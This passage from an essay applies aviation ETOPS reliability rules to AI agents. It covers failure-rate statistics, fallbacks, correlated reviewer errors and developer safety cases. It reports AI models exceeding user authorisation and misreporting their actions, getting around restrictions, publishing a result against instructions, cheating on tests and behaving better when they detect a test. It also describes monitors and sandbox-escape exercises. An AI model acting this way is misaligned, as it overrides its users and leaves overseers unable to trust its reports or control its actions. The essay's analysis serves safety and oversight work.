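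Nor can METR's results easily tell us how often very rare failures happen. METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve is logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length rises. The odds are 4 to 1 at 80 percent success and 999 to 1 at 99.9 percent, and

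ln 999 ÷ ln 4 = 4.98.

On this logarithmic scale, the 99.9 percent horizon is about five times as far from the 50 percent horizon as the 80 percent one is. Suppose that a model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon a fifth as long. Its 99.9 percent horizon would then be

16 hours ÷ 5^4.98 = about 19 seconds.

The 19 seconds shouldn't be taken literally, because eight runs of each task provide almost no evidence about failures that happen once in 1,000 attempts. Even at 50 percent, METR's margins of error are about a factor of two in each direction. In March, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks generally changed the 80 percent horizons more than the 50 percent ones.

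Results from real work may be lower still. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35 percent of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to argue that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates how long a task agents can handle in practice. His argument matters more for deciding whether to buy an agent than for judging its safety, because an agent that fails often may still fail harmlessly.

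To learn how often the fallback fails, the company has to test the fallback. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses requires

3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 trials without a failure.

If one trial fails, the company needs about 4,700 in total. At 250 minutes each, 3,000 restorations would take 12,500 hours if run one at a time. A company could finish them in just over five days by running 100 at once, a shortcut that aircraft manufacturers don't have.

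Larger tests are possible too. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks to check whether its GPT-6 Astra model kept to what users had authorised. If a model completed 54,000 independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1 in 18,000, but only for tasks like those in the simulation.

### Copies that fail together

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, and trials of AI agents often aren't. Copies of a model are identical, so an unusual database that causes one copy to make a mistake will probably do the same to the others. Three thousand restorations of a single backup would mostly repeat one experiment. The trials need to cover different databases and different faults.

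The same weakness can affect the approval itself if an AI reviewer uses the same model as the agent. Suppose that an agent proposes a harmful plan once in 1,000 times, and that the reviewer misses 1 in 100 of these. If their errors are independent, a harmful plan gets through once in 100,000 times. But if a tenth of the harmful plans rest on a mistake that the reviewer always shares, the rate becomes

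1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = about 1 in 9,200,

or 11 times as high. Shared faults can also spread quickly. By mid-October 2026 more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

This is the same problem as a mechanic leaving the seals out of every engine, and the aviation remedies are a reasonable place to start. The company could have a person or another developer's model review the plan, just as an airline puts a second technician on the other engine. It could add ordinary software checks, such as comparing the number of customer records before and after the migration. It could also migrate one database and wait a few days before starting on the rest, which would limit the damage from a shared fault even if nobody had predicted it.

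People are probably still better than AI systems at reviewing plans that call for judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research, including some tasks with no answer that a computer could check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no useful evaluations among those the models designed, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a fallback is good enough somewhat resembles both tasks, but neither tests it directly.

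The company also shouldn't rely on a second copy of the agent to repair the damage. On planes with Trent 1000 engines, the failure of one engine put the other in the conditions most likely to break it. A botched migration may similarly leave a database in a state the model has never encountered.

### Records that expire

An airline can fly the same engine type for decades, but developers replace AI models within months. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, within two months of GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, no model would stay current long enough to build the 12-month record that ETOPS uses.

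An old model's record doesn't automatically apply to its successor either. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and didn't always report accurately what it had done. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it was worse than its predecessor in both respects. A company that had lengthened its approved stretches because of GPT-6 Astra's record would have been wrong to keep them for the new model.

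AI agents accumulate experience quickly. A thousand copies running day and night reach 250,000 hours, the FAA's usual minimum for engines, in less than 11 days. But, as with engines, hours spread over many copies can miss faults that appear only in long use. A million one-hour jobs, for example, would reveal little about how an agent performs on the third day of a single job.

Early ETOPS is the best precedent for a system with no record. An AI developer could similarly test each new model on the failures of earlier ones, run it for the longest stretch the developer wants approved, and track its faults closely once customers are using it. The 737's run of early shutdowns is a reason not to rely too heavily on clean results, so the first approvals should still cover only short stretches.

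OpenAI followed much of this pattern with its long-horizon model. During limited internal use in 2026, the model got around restrictions in ways OpenAI's evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access under monitoring.

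In July, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but the company didn't say how many hours or tasks this covered, so nobody else can work out a failure rate. It also acknowledged that the model wouldn't necessarily repeat its behaviour in a replay. The case is better evidence that a developer can cut back and restore access than that OpenAI restored it at the right time.

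Part of the track record can still apply after the model is replaced. If the agent has no access to the backups, replacing the model doesn't change how often restoring from them works. This is a good reason to have the fallback provide as much of the protection as possible, since evidence about its reliability can accumulate over several years.

### Behaviour under test

An AI model may pick up signs of a test, such as artificial data, and behave better than it would in real use. Thousands of trials without a failure would then show only how it behaves in tests, and running more wouldn't help. None of the aviation rules deals with this problem, because an engine can't detect that it is on a test stand.

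Models can also cheat on tests. In June, METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task prohibited. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would help only if developers can detect when a model recognises a test. Evidence from ordinary work is harder for a model to game, and such work exposed some of the long-horizon model's failures. A company could therefore use tests to decide whether an agent may start at all, and count only ordinary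 work towards longer stretches.

Designing the fallback for an uncooperative agent also makes the agent's behaviour in tests less important. If the agent can't alter the backup, the company doesn't need to know whether it would try, but someone has to establish that it can't. Before OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Such exercises are worth doing, but finding several flaws is also a reason to suspect that there are more.

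### Harm that a fallback cannot undo

After a successful diversion, the passengers are safe on the ground, but an agent can do lasting harm even when its fallback works perfectly. During the migration, it might send customers false information or publish their addresses, and restoring the database would not undo either. In one of OpenAI's tests, the long-horizon model posted a result on a public site after the company had told it to share the result only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

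This is the most serious limit on the comparison. ETOPS offers a partial answer. A nearby airport doesn't put out a cargo fire, so the rules also require fire suppression. For the migration, the equivalent would be blocking the agent's access to the internet and email, and hiding customers' names and addresses wherever it doesn't need them. OpenAI took a similar approach to training after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes cutting the company's training systems off from the live internet.

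Such restrictions make an agent less useful. Some jobs also consist almost entirely of actions that nobody can undo, such as paying suppliers or publishing announcements. Limiting the length of the stretch achieves little in these jobs, since a single payment can do the damage. The company should approve each action separately or leave the job to a person.

### Who does the measuring

US airlines must report every engine shutdown to the FAA, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to count and publish. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders reported them. OpenAI also warned that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs, just as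 a list of engine shutdowns doesn't give a failure rate without the total engine-hours.

Outside evaluators see more, but developers limit their access and what they can publish. METR had 10 business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary (METR 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October, and Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

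Aircraft manufacturers run most of their own tests too, so self-testing alone is no reason to reject a developer's results. But in aviation the FAA defines what counts as an engine shutdown, receives regular data on the world fleet and can refuse an approval. An AI developer that sets its own definitions could leave out awkward cases, much as an engine that idles for the rest of a flight to Hawaii doesn't count as shut down.

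OpenAI's 28 September proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, is the closest the company has come to an approval process of this kind. It calls for structured safety documentation, or a safety case, before a developer continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Someone from another team would write a report arguing against the safety case, and each senior reviewer would have a veto, as 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The company would also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if a new flaw undermined the case.

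By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. These reviews happen in stages, as ETOPS approvals do, and the power to pause training runs over a new flaw resembles the FAA's response to the Trent 1000. But the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the September guidelines cover training runs, not the plans of agents already in use. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour emerges with each new level of capability.

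The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that an internal review can stop a commercial release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. But OpenAI judged the model against its own standard. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described where the model fell short, but her remarks quoted in the article don't give an acceptable failure rate, whereas the ETOPS limits on engine shutdowns are public.

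On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed limits for the whole industry. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, and that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

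Perplexity is also more like an aircraft's range than its engine shutdown rate, because it indicates what a model might be able to do, not how often its safeguards fail. OpenAI's suggested test for crossing the first threshold is whether the developer can reliably monitor the model, which is closer to what ETOPS measures.

Companies that use agents can keep records without waiting for the developers. They would need to count the approved stretches, how often they used the fallback and how often it failed. A company that ran 50 migrations a year and rehearsed its fallback once for each would take 60 years to complete 3,000 trials. Companies could pool their data, as regulators do for an engine's world fleet, but they would have to share records of their failures and agree on what counts as a failure.
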